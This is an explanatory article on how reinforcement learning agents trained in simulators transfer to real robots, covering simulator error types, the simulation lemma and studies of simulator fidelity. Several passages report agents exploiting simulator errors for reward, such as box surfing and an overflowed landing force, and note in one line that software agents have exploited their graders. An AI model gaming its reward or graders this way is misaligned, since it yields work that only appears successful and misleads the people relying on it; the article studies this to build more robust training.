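# High-fidelity training environments and the robustness of deployed reinforcement learning agents

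## What a training environment is and what an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a system that observes and acts, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its training environment determines what it observes, what its actions do, and what earns it reward. For robots, vehicles and industrial machinery, this environment is usually a simulator that imitates the real system. After training, developers deploy the agent in the real system, which never quite matches the simulator. Whether the agent still performs well there depends heavily on the design of the training environment.

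Some skills survive the move much better than others. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts learning to walk with learning to hammer a nail. His walking example is the Figure 02 humanoid. According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, thousands of simulated copies of the robot, each with different physical parameters, practised on varied terrain and through trips, slips and shoves. They gathered years of experience in a few hours. The company then ran the resulting neural network on ten real robots with no further training, and they walked. (The simulator did not do all the work: a fast torque controller on each real robot corrected for errors in the simulated motors.)

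Walking is easier to simulate than hammering because, as the roboticist Brian Machado told Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything." A hammer shifts in the hand, and its motion depends on forces and friction at every point where a finger touches it. If the simulator gets those forces or the friction slightly wrong, the agent can learn a grip that works only in the simulator.

Lee illustrates the hammering half of the contrast with a clip that shows awkward learning, not a failed transfer to reality. The clip comes from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), an experiment conducted entirely in simulation. Reinforcement learning alone could solve the task, but with odd strategies that coped poorly with variation; adding 25 human demonstrations made the motion more natural and more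 robust. More recently, in *SimToolReal* (2026), Kedia, Lum and colleagues had a policy trained only in simulation pick up, turn and swing real hammers. It did better with a 36-gram claw hammer than with a 331-gram mallet. Their score measures how much of a demonstrated motion the tool follows, so it shows that the swing transfers but not that the policy can drive a nail. They warn that following the motion does not guarantee success where forces are high. The broader contrast still holds. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, simulated walking now routinely transfers without real-world fine-tuning, while handling objects typically takes some real data.

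### States, actions, rewards and policies

Understanding AI describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that takes boxes off a shelf and puts them in a chute, at about 40 seconds per box. Suppose an engineer wants to train a similar robot by reinforcement learning.

At each moment the world is in some *state*, which includes the position and speed of every joint and the position, weight and slipperiness of every box. The robot's sensors provide an *observation*, which contains only part of the state. The robot chooses an *action*, such as closing the gripper. The world then changes to a new state, which is called a *transition*, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that picks actions from observations, and is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the robot facing the shelf to the box landing in the chute or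 on the floor.

The standard mathematical form for this is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, γ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning for the warehouse robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | State space | Every possible arrangement of robot, boxes, shelf and chute, including quantities that no sensor measures |
| A | Action space | Every command the robot can send to its joints and gripper |
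| T | Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action: the box lifts, slips or stays put |
| R | Reward function | +1 for a box in the chute, −1 for a box on the floor, 0 otherwise |
| γ | Discount factor | A number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay; here 0.999 |

This form assumes that the agent sees the whole state. A robot with a camera sees only part of it, so researchers often add a sensor model O, which maps states to observations, and call the process *partially observable*. The agent must then infer the rest of the state from what has happened so far. Kedia and colleagues gave their policy a network with memory so that it can infer a tool's hidden physical properties from how the tool responds to handling.

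The agent's aim is to maximize its expected *return*, the discounted sum of its rewards over an episode:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over many episodes. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, a careful policy that always delivers its box after 40 seconds, at step 400, has a return of 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 0.670. A hurried policy finishes in half the time, when a point is worth 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.819, but it drops one box in ten. Its return is 0.9 × 0.819 − 0.1 × 0.819 = 0.655, so the careful policy is slightly better by this measure.

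The learning algorithm usually has no access to the formulas for T and R. It runs episodes, records which actions led to high returns, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. Everything the agent learns about boxes comes from these episodes, so it maximizes the return in the training environment, and no step of the procedure refers to the warehouse.

### Software, hardware and the real thing

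In a software simulator, a dynamics model computes the next state from the current state and action, a sensor model produces the observation, and a few more lines of code calculate the reward. A hardware simulator imitates some of the real conditions with physical equipment, such as a treadmill in place of the ground or a test bench that loads a motor the way a moving vehicle would. Hardware-in-the-loop set-ups combine the two by connecting real components to a simulation of the rest.

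Training on the real system would remove the problem of imitation, because real trials include the machine's actual friction, slack and delay, even the effects that nobody knows how to model. But real trials are slow. A million attempts at 40 seconds each would occupy one warehouse robot day and night for about fifteen months, not counting repairs or the time to put boxes back on the shelf. Some hardware cannot run continuously. Understanding AI quotes an analyst's estimate that Unitree's G1 humanoid needs ten minutes of rest after every five to fifteen minutes of work. Software has no such limit, and *Physical AI* recounts that Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs physics and training on the same graphics processor, let researchers train four-legged walking in minutes.

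Real trials can also be dangerous. Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random, and a legged robot that loses its balance can injure people nearby. In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) give two main reasons why reinforcement learning mostly stays inside simulators: real data is scarce, and harmful actions have unacceptable results.

Agents can also learn in the real world. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that, with demonstrations, their simulated hand needed only the equivalent of a few hours of experience on a real robot. The company Physical Intelligence used 176 human-guided examples, about eight hours of data, to teach a real robot to turn a sock inside out. Lee calls such methods much slower and more expensive than simulation, which seems right wherever simulation works.

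### Four kinds of simulator error

Da and colleagues sort the differences between a simulator and reality by the part of the decision process that they affect: observation, action, transition or reward. (Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same four headings to agents built on language models.)

An observation error is a difference between what the agent sees in training and what it would see in deployment. For example, the simulated depth camera measures the distance to every box perfectly, but a real one returns blanks where the box has a shiny wrapper.

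An action error means the robot's commands have a different effect in the warehouse than in the simulator. The simulated gripper closes the instant the policy commands it, but the real one closes a tenth of a second later, after the arm has moved.

A transition error is a mistake in how the simulator determines what happens after an action. Suppose the simulated cardboard is a little too grippy, so that the hurried policy from the example above drops one box in twenty instead of one in ten. Its simulated return rises to 0.95 × 0.819 − 0.05 × 0.819 = 0.737, well above the careful policy's 0.670. This error of five percentage points in one probability is enough to make training favour hurrying, even though the hurried policy's return in the warehouse is only 0.655, less than the careful policy's.

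A reward error credits the wrong outcome. The simulator awards a point when a box crosses the edge of the chute, but real boxes that go in at an angle jam there. Unlike the other errors, this one affects the robot only through the behaviour it learns in training, because a deployed robot does not need its reward function. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) excludes reward changes from its account of robustness in deployment for this reason.

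These categories overlap. Da and colleagues treat motor delay as a source of action error, while *Physical AI*, which has no separate heading for actions, puts it under dynamics. The label matters little as long as someone finds the delay.

### The sim-to-real gap

The usual summary of all these errors is a single number for each policy. Following Da and colleagues, the *sim-to-real gap* of a policy π is

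G(π) = performance of π in simulation − performance of π in reality

with the same measure on both sides, for instance the percentage of boxes delivered. A positive gap means that the policy does worse in reality. A negative one is possible too, if the simulator is harsher than the world.

The gap belongs to a policy, not to a simulator. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep the two ideas apart by calling the difference between the environments the *reality gap* and the difference in a policy's results the *performance gap*. They define the dynamics part of the reality gap as

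G_dyn = E[D(T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a))]

This quantity is the average divergence between the next state the simulator predicts and what really follows, taken over the states s and actions a that occur in reality. D can be any measure of divergence. The average can be large while the performance gap stays small, if the policy does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore hold that exact replication is neither achievable nor necessary.

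They then state the objective of sim-to-real transfer as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap. Taken literally, that cannot be right, because the gap measures how far a simulated score overstates a real one and does not measure whether either score is good. Suppose policy A delivers 95% of boxes in simulation and 80% in the warehouse, while policy B delivers 42% and 40%. B has a gap of 2 points and A has a gap of 15, but any warehouse manager would choose A because it delivers twice as many boxes in the warehouse. A robot that never moves would have a gap of zero because it delivers no boxes in either setting.

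*DexSim2Real* (2026), a study of robot hands, compares training methods on tool use. Two of them vary the simulator's parameters during training, one in a plain way and one with automatic adjustment. The plain method scored 57.8% in simulation and 28.4% on the real robot, while the automatic one scored 56.2% and 38.2%. Choosing between them by simulated score would have meant picking the one that did worse on the real robot. The study's own method scored 77.2% in simulation and 67.8% on the real robot. A useful report of transfer therefore gives both scores as well as the gap.

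### Robustness, and what an environment contributes to it

*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance and safety when conditions differ from those of training. Definitions vary in scope. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects several that concern uncertainty about the environment, then extends the idea to uncertainty in all the information the agent receives. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which the agent's observations, its actions or the environment itself can be disturbed. They found that current algorithms often fell short even when only one of these was disturbed. An agent is robust only to particular kinds of change, so a robot that copes with heavy boxes may still fail under a flickering lamp.

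A good training environment supplies three different things towards it, and can have any of them without the others.

The first is accuracy, or *fidelity*, which is how closely the environment reproduces the real system in the respects that matter to the policy. Engineers also use "high-fidelity" for simulators with elaborate physics and graphics, as *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024) does, but that detail helps only if the policy can use it. Figure's walking policy relies on the robot's sense of its own body, so photorealistic scenery would not help it.

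*Coverage* is how much of the range of conditions in deployment also occurs in training. An environment can model S, A, T and R perfectly and still start every episode with the same box on the same shelf. Kedia and colleagues show the effect of narrow coverage in an experiment where simulator inaccuracy can't explain the results, because both training and testing took place in simulation. They trained specialist policies, each on one tool and one motion. The specialists did well on the tool and motion they had trained on, but they could follow only the first few steps of a new motion, and they did even worse with a different tool of the same type. A policy trained on many randomly generated tools handled all of these cases.

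An accurate simulator can still leave out hazards. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, had a few robots that began to fall over whenever they crouched, its technology chief told Understanding AI. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching pulled a cable loose. A simulator could reproduce the leg's design accurately and cover every floor in the building without containing this failure. Simulation is well suited to such events because engineers can stage them on demand without anyone getting hurt. But the reward also has to penalize them. Under the reward function in the table above, a robot that knocks a worker over on its way to the chute still receives its full point.

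## How errors in a simulator become failures in deployment

A simulator can include every hazard in a building and still give one of them the wrong probability. As a result, a policy may take a small extra risk at every step, which adds up to a large risk over a whole episode. The policy may also learn to exploit the error, because training reinforces any behavior that earns reward in the simulator, including behavior that earns it only because the simulator is wrong.

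### Two routes

Suppose a robot has to cross a wet loading bay. The short route takes ten steps and pays 10 points, but the robot may slip at any step, and a fall ends the episode and costs 100 points. The long route goes round the bay on dry floor and always pays 6. If the chance of slipping is p at each step, the robot completes the short route with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Leaving out discounting, the short route is then worth

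V(p) = 10(1 − p)¹⁰ − 100[1 − (1 − p)¹⁰]

| | Slip chance per step | Chance of a fall | Short route | Long route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.9 | 6 |
| Break-even | 0.37% | 3.6% | 6.0 | 6 |
| Real floor | 2% | 18.3% | −10.1 | 6 |

The agent learns to take the short route, which is the right choice in the simulator. On the real floor it would have done 16.1 points better by going round.

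The error in a single step is only 1.9 percentage points, but over ten steps it raises the chance of a fall by about 17 percentage points. A fall scores 110 points less than a crossing, so this increase accounts for the whole drop from 8.9 to −10.1. A test of one-step predictions would hardly reveal the problem, since "no slip" is the right prediction 98 times in 100 even on the real floor.

An error in the other direction does much less harm. If the simulated floor were slippery and the real floor nearly safe, the agent would go round and collect 6 points in both settings. It would miss out on 2.9 points, but probably nobody would notice, because its sim-to-real gap would be zero.

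### The search for errors that pay

Now suppose the building has ten short routes, each with a real slip chance of 2%. The simulator is right about nine of them but gives the tenth a slip chance of 0.1%. The average error across the ten routes is 0.19 percentage points, a tenth of what it was. The agent does exactly as badly as before, because it tries all the routes in the simulator and settles on the tenth. If the simulator had made the tenth route too slippery instead, the agent would have avoided it and the error would have done no harm.

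Training steers the policy towards behaviour that the simulator overrates and away from behaviour that it underrates. The simulator will therefore tend to overrate the trained policy, even if the simulator's errors average out to zero across all possible behaviour. This gets worse when the policy has more behaviours to choose from, because each is another chance for the simulator to overrate one.

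*Simulator exploitation* means that a policy earns reward through an error in the simulator that the real system does not share. An odd solution that would also work on the real system does not qualify. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning. In one, researchers removed the rule that ended an episode when a simulated humanoid's torso dropped too low, and the humanoid fell over and slid along on its hips, which might also work on a real floor. A clearer case of exploitation is a game of hide-and-seek from 2020, in which agents climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the other team's shelter. They could do so only because the simulator let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground.

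*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a 1997 experiment in which a researcher named Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Evolutionary algorithms keep and vary the programs that score best, so they exploit simulator errors much as reinforcement learning does. Controllers with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, which raised suspicions about the simulator. The controllers had produced a force so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored this as a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. On a real carrier, that force would presumably have wrecked the aircraft.

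*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports an agent's scores in both a simulator and the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, using a neural network that had learned to imitate the game from 10,000 episodes of random play. In early trials, the agent found a way of moving that put out fireballs as they formed, which the real game does not allow. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100. A setting called temperature controlled how random the network's predictions were.

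| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survived for 210 steps in the real game, longer than the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from and hardly needed to search for an exploit. Higher temperatures made the learned game harder to play and harder to exploit, and at 1.15 the agent survived longer in the real game than in the learned one.

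In robotics, inaccurate contact modelling is a key contributor to errors in simulated dynamics, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. *ConCent* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, reports that policies trained in simulation often exploit unrealistic contact and then fail to transfer. *WoVR* (2026) shows a learned simulator predicting a successful grasp where the real robot misses, so the learning algorithm receives a false success signal. Simulator errors have also produced navigation agents that slid along walls and a humanoid jump that failed on landing. Software agents have exploited their graders in a similar way.

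### The simulation lemma

How much can a small error cost in general? The standard answer is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It needs a measure of one-step error, and the usual one is the *total variation distance* between two probability distributions P and Q over next states:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|

This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q. On the short route, the event with the largest difference is a slip, so the distance is 2% − 0.1% = 1.9%.

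Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the simulator and the real system over all states and actions, and let every reward lie between 0 and R_max. Write V_π for the expected return of policy π. Then for every policy,

|V_π(real) − V_π(simulator)| ≤ R_max/(1 − γ)² × ε

The proof replaces simulated steps by real ones, one at a time:

1. No return can exceed R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1 − γ). That is the most that can separate the best next state from the worst.
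2. Let the first step follow the real system and all later steps follow the simulator. Compared with a run that stays in the simulator, at most ε of the probability has moved to different next states, so the expected return from there on changes by at most ε × R_max/(1 − γ).
3. Replace the second step, then the third, and so on. Each replacement changes the return by at most the same amount, discounted for the delay. The discounts γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to less than 1/(1 − γ).

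Multiplying the two quantities gives the bound. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice, once because an error can occur at every step and once because each error can affect all later reward. An error in the reward function contributes only one such factor. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites the squared factor as the reason some methods run a learned simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time.

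With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the bound is 0.01 × R_max/0.01², or 100 R_max. The largest possible return is R_max/(1 − 0.99), which is also 100 R_max. Any two returns differ by at most that much, so the bound provides no guarantee for a simulator that is 99% accurate at every step.

Part of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it lets the simulator misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step, so that after a hundred steps it has misplaced everything and after two hundred it has misplaced more than there is. In fact at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the probability must still agree after a hundred steps. Counting this way, and taking the rewards as correct, they get

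|V_π(real) − V_π(simulator)| ≤ R_max × [1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))]

which comes to about 50 R_max for the same numbers. No better bound is possible, because they also construct a case that reaches it. It has one state that pays the full reward at every step and another that pays nothing and has no exit. In one version of the system the agent stays in the paying state for ever, and in the other it drops out with probability 1% at each step. This is uncomfortably close to a walking robot that can fall and cannot get up.

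The improvement shrinks when someone uses the simulator to choose a policy. The simulated value may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one selected in training, so the loss from choosing the wrong policy can be up to twice the value error. With an error of 50 R_max, that loss is again nearly the largest possible return. For the warehouse robot, with γ = 0.999, the tight bound on the value error of a single policy is already 91% of the largest return.

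In practice simulators with errors of 1% and more do produce working policies, so the worst case can't be typical. It requires the full error to occur at every step, always in the direction that matters. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prove a version of the lemma that keeps track of where the errors are:

|V_π(real) − V_π(simulator)| ≤ γR_max/(1 − γ) × Σ d_π(s, a) × TV(s, a)

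Here TV(s, a) is the one-step error at state s and action a, and d_π(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy visits that pair in the real system, with later visits discounted. An error counts in proportion to how often the policy encounters it, which is why the loading-bay simulator is exactly right for a policy that takes the long route but badly wrong for one that takes the short route.

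### Average accuracy and accuracy where the policy goes

Developers usually check a simulator against recordings of the real system, so they measure its average error only over the recorded states. The trained policy may visit quite different states. The 2022 survey therefore gives a second form of the lemma, with one term for the simulator's average error on the recorded data and another for how far the trained policy departs from the policy that collected the data.

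*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) shows that the two kinds of accuracy can differ widely. It examines a neural network that simulates the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh trained policies inside versions of this network, then tested them in a conventional physics model of the robot, which stood in for reality.

Some of the versions learned only from a 200-second recording of a robot that trotted and never fell. They predicted held-out parts of the recording accurately, but the policies trained inside them fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model, compared with at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators. The states and commands these policies produced in simulation were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a competent policy. A recording without falls gives a simulator no information about what a fall looks like, so reinforcement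 learning could find movements that should have ended in a fall but didn't in the simulator.

In another experiment Singh took a version that did produce walking policies and fine-tuned copies of it on data from the physics model, the very system in which the policies would have to walk. All 18 copies that Singh tested became better at predicting that system one step and eight steps ahead. Even so, 13 of them produced policies that failed. Picking the three copies with the lowest one-step error would have meant picking three failures. (Singh chose the copies to find the point at which policies stop walking, so 13 out of 18 is not a typical failure rate.)

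Accumulated error probably contributed too, since only 2 of the 18 copies improved at 100 steps. Elsewhere in the audit, networks trained to predict a single step were more accurate than the standard ones at one step, but their error after 100 steps was 2.6 times as large. These results come from one simulated robot with one gait, and none were tested on hardware. They still show that a simulator can become less useful for training while becoming more accurate by the usual measure.

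### Fitting a simulator against its worst policy

Dann and colleagues set out four criteria, from most to least demanding, for what a simulator should match if average accuracy is the wrong target.

| Criterion | What must match | In the loading bay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectories | The probability of every sequence of states and actions, whatever the policy | Everything that happens in the bay, down to the ripples in the puddles |
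| One-step transitions | The probability of each next state, wherever the policies of interest go | The slip chance at each step |
| Policy values | The expected return of every policy of interest | −10.1 for the short route and 6 for the long one |
| Optimal value | The best return that any policy can achieve | 6 |

A perfect digital twin would match the real system's trajectories, but this is out of reach for any large system. Matching only the optimal value is far too weak a requirement, because a simulator that swapped the values of the two routes would still have the correct optimal value but would lead the robot across the wet floor.

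Dann and colleagues take accurate policy values as the goal. Their example is a room in which a television plays static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts trajectories badly, because most of the picture is wrong at every moment. If the static doesn't affect the task, the same simulator still gives exactly the right policy values, and all its capacity can be used for things that do matter. This holds only for policies that ignore the screen. A camera-based policy that has never seen a flickering television might react to one, which would be an ordinary observation error.

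They then turn the fitting of a simulator into a game between two players. One player chooses a simulator, and the other looks for the policy whose value that simulator gets most wrong:

minimize over simulators [ maximize over policies |V_π(real) − V_π(simulator)| ]

A simulator that does well in this game has no badly misjudged policy for training to find. Searching through every policy is impractical, however, so Dann and colleagues look for conditions under which a small average error on the training data is enough. Their condition uses a *coverage constant* κ, the smallest number for which

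d_π(s, a) ≤ κ × d_data(s, a)

for all policies of interest and all states and actions, where d_data is the share of the data at that state and action. The value error of every such policy is then at most κ × γR_max/(1 − γ) times the average total variation error on the data.

Suppose the engineers at the loading bay have recorded 10,000 steps, only ten of them on the short route. A policy that takes the short route spends all its time there, a thousand times the share in the data. κ is even larger, because d_π counts visits rather than shares. Averaged over the data, the slip error is only a thousandth of 1.9 percentage points, so the simulator looks very accurate. Multiplying by a thousand gives the full error on the short route, 1.9 points. With a slip chance of 2%, ten recorded steps contain no slip 82% of the time, so such an error could easily arise. If the data contained no steps on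 the short route, κ would be infinite and the guarantee would be void.

The remedy is to collect data where a policy could exploit the simulator, which first requires finding those places. Dann and colleagues' main theoretical result is that reinforcement learning can find them. The new task keeps the real system's transitions but replaces the reward with the simulator's error at each step, measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. They prove that no policy's value error exceeds γL_v times the best return in this new task, where L_v limits how sharply value can change between neighbouring states. Training an agent to collect as much model error as it can is therefore a reasonable way to find policies that could exploit the simulator.

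The theorem is a bound in one direction only, although they call this a duality. A policy can run into a lot of error that has no effect on its value. For example, a simulator that leaves out the television's static is wrong whenever the screen is in view, so an agent rewarded for error could score highly by standing in front of it. Dann and colleagues raise a similar worry about a robot that has already fallen and is thrashing on the ground. Their working algorithm mixes some of the task's own reward into the error reward, which keeps the search near behaviour that a competent policy might show.

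The method also needs real trials in the places where the simulator is wrong. On the wet floor, the agent would learn the true chance of slipping by falling about once every fifty steps. Dann and colleagues list the freedom to choose where to sample as an assumption, which is a strong one for dangerous systems.

Their experiments start with a small two-dimensional world in which wind blows through a gap in a wall. After training on random data, the algorithm correctly located its largest errors around the gap and collected its next data there. They then measured prediction error on five standard control problems, from a pendulum with 3 state variables to a running robot with 23. They deliberately made the initial data sparse in the regions with the most difficult physics, such as foot contacts and joint limits. Compared with conventional fitting, their method cut the error in those regions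 by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favors their method, because their simulator could collect more data while the conventional one had only the sparse initial data.

The test of transfer is fairer. For four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, a pendulum and a two-joint arm), each method used a million steps in the real environment to build a simulator. The baseline collected its data with a policy that maximized the task's reward, while Dann and colleagues used the error-seeking policy. They then trained a new policy from scratch in each simulator and ran it in the real environment. Over five runs, policies trained in the simulators built with error-seeking data came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's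 simulators failed on three. Dann and colleagues fitted their final simulator by ordinary likelihood, so the improvement probably came mostly from the choice of data.

The "real environment" in these tests was MuJoCo, a physics simulator, so the experiments show transfer from a learned simulator to a hand-written one. The tasks are also very simple by the standards of robotics. The experiments allowed a million steps even for systems such as a pendulum, which would take about 28 hours on a physical machine at ten decisions a second.

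## Deciding which parts of the environment must be accurate

The method of Dann and colleagues searches automatically for simulator errors that a policy could exploit. An engineer can get a cruder version of this information manually by introducing errors into one part of the simulator at a time and measuring how much worse the trained policy becomes. Parts that make a large difference need accurate modelling, and the rest can stay rough.

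### Ranking the parts

Suppose a company is training a wheeled robot to deliver parcels along city pavements. Its engineers could proceed as follows:

1. List the parts of the simulator that might be wrong.
2. Estimate a plausible error for each part, from repeated measurements, data sheets or the disagreement between two simulators.
3. Put one of these errors into a copy of the simulator, train a policy in the copy, and test that policy in the original.
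4. Rank the parts by how far performance falls, and start improving the part at the top.
5. Repeat, because the ranking can change once the largest error has gone.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Part with an error | Plausible error | Deliveries completed | Loss | Work to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 92% | – | – |
| Motor delay | 80 milliseconds too short | 61% | 31 points | 1 day |
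| Lighting | No low sun | 79% | 13 points | 15 days |
| Friction | Wet paving a third too grippy | 84% | 8 points | 4 days |
| Camera noise | Half the real level | 90% | 2 points | 2 days |

Motor delay clearly comes first. Inaccurate lighting reduces successful deliveries more than inaccurate friction does, but it takes nearly four times as long to fix, so the engineers might reasonably fix friction second. With 1,000 simulated deliveries per row, chance alone moves each percentage by about a point, so the loss from camera noise may not be real. The order also depends on the measure used, and lighting should come first if the policy trained without low sun fails by driving into cyclists.

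Testing one existing policy in several altered simulators takes much less compute than the retraining in step 3, but it can miss the worst errors. In the loading-bay example, a policy that already takes the long, dry route gets the same score whatever the slip chance, so friction looks irrelevant. The problem appears only with retraining, when a simulator with too low a slip chance produces a policy that drives the robot across the wet floor.

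The ranking also depends on how large the errors are likely to be in practice. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) tests how well a navigation policy tolerates errors in the assumed position and direction of its cameras, measured as a percentage of the range over which each parameter varied in training. Performance held up with errors of 10% in camera position but only 2.5% in yaw, the angle to left or right. Whether yaw is four times as critical depends on how accurately people mount cameras.

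A ranking from simulation could itself be wrong, so it is worth comparing with a few real trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this. If S_d is a policy's success rate under disturbance d, its normalized sensitivity to that disturbance is

I_d = (S_max − S_d)/(S_max − S_min)

where S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest success rates under any of the disturbances. The most damaging disturbance scores 1 and the least damaging scores 0. The same scaling turns the table above into 1 for motor delay, 0.38 for lighting, 0.21 for friction and 0 for camera noise. If real trials give a similar pattern, the engineers can have some confidence in their priorities. The formula discards the absolute scale, however, so a policy that never loses more than three points can have the same pattern as one that loses 31.

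### Errors with a threshold

*Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) derives how a trained policy's parameters shift when the simulator's parameters change slightly, which gives a quick way to estimate the effect of small errors. The derivative applies only to small changes, so it can miss errors that do no harm until they reach a certain size.

Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity*, found a very sharp threshold. Their robot moves an ultrasound probe over an artificial abdomen, and the policy has to find a particular view from the ultrasound images. They trained policies in simulators that distorted how the anatomy in the image changed as the probe moved but kept individual images about equally realistic. They ran 100 real trials at each level of distortion.

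| Average distortion | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 4.5 mm | 99% | 100% |
| 5.0 mm | 100% | 73% |
| 5.5 mm | 100% | 2% |
| 7.5 mm | 100% | 0% |

An engineer who tested an error of 4.5 mm would conclude that this part of the simulator hardly matters, but at 5.5 mm it would appear to be the most important part, so it is worth testing several sizes of error for each part. Neither simulated success nor the usual measure of image realism predicted the collapse.

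Qian and colleagues explain the threshold with a short calculation. Let e be the probe's typical distance from its target. In simulation, each correction multiplies e by a factor ρ below 1, so the probe homes in. On the real robot, in simplified form,

next e ≤ (ρ + kL) × e + β

L is the rate at which the mismatch between simulated and real image changes grows with the size of the probe's movement. The constant k measures how strongly the policy and robot react to that mismatch, and β covers the errors that don't depend on movement. Suppose ρ is 0.8. If kL is 0.1, the probe still homes in, but the bound on its final distance from the target doubles, from β/0.2 to β/0.1. If kL is 0.2, the factor reaches 1 and the probe is no longer guaranteed to settle.

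This explains why the failure is sudden, but it doesn't give a safe limit for other developers to adopt. Real success was 69% at an estimated L of 18 in one experiment and 98% at an estimated L of 32 in another.

### The case for simpler simulators

Engineers who use a ranking to decide where accuracy would help most are assuming that more accuracy never hurts. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) challenged that assumption in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. They trained four-legged robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building using a depth camera. Once a second, the policy set the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds.

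Truong and colleagues used two simulation platforms, Habitat and iGibson, to compare two ways of simulating how a robot responds to a velocity command. The motion-only simulator moved the robot straight to wherever the commanded velocity would take it, unless something was in the way. The full-physics simulator used a walking controller to turn the command into joint torques, and calculated forces and contacts 240 times a second. They trained three policies with each method, then tested each policy on Spot, a robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby that was not part of training. Every policy ran the same five routes, for 15 real episodes per method.

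| Training simulator | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Commands per real episode | Close approaches to obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habitat, motion only | 93.3% | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Habitat, full physics | 60.0% | 40.0% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, full physics | 20.0% | 67.7% | 76.8 | 12.9 |

(Ten successes in 15 would be 66.7%, so the 67.7% is presumably a misprint.)

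Part of the explanation is that motion-only simulation runs faster. For Unitree's A1, a smaller robot, three days of motion-only training provided about 500 million steps of experience, while seven days of training with full physics provided about 50 million. When Truong and colleagues tested both kinds of policy with full physics, the motion-only policies still did 12 percentage points better.

The full-physics policies had also adapted to the quirks of one simulator. Truong and colleagues tested this by moving policies between simulators. A1 policies trained with full physics in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of full-physics tests there but only 22.3% in iGibson, even though both simulators use versions of the same physics engine. Policies trained in iGibson without any physics succeeded in 62.1% of full-physics tests, compared with 24.2% for those trained with it.

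These tests were a little unfair to the full-physics policies, which had trained with a different walking controller because the better one used in the tests was too slow for training. But when Truong and colleagues repeated the tests with the training controller, the motion-only policies still did better in nearly every case.

The trials on Spot can't separate the two explanations, since the full-physics policies had both less experience and the wrong physics. Lack of experience may not be the only cause, because iGibson's full-physics policies did better on the real robot than Habitat's, even though iGibson is much slower. However, the difference was ten successes against six, which could easily be chance.

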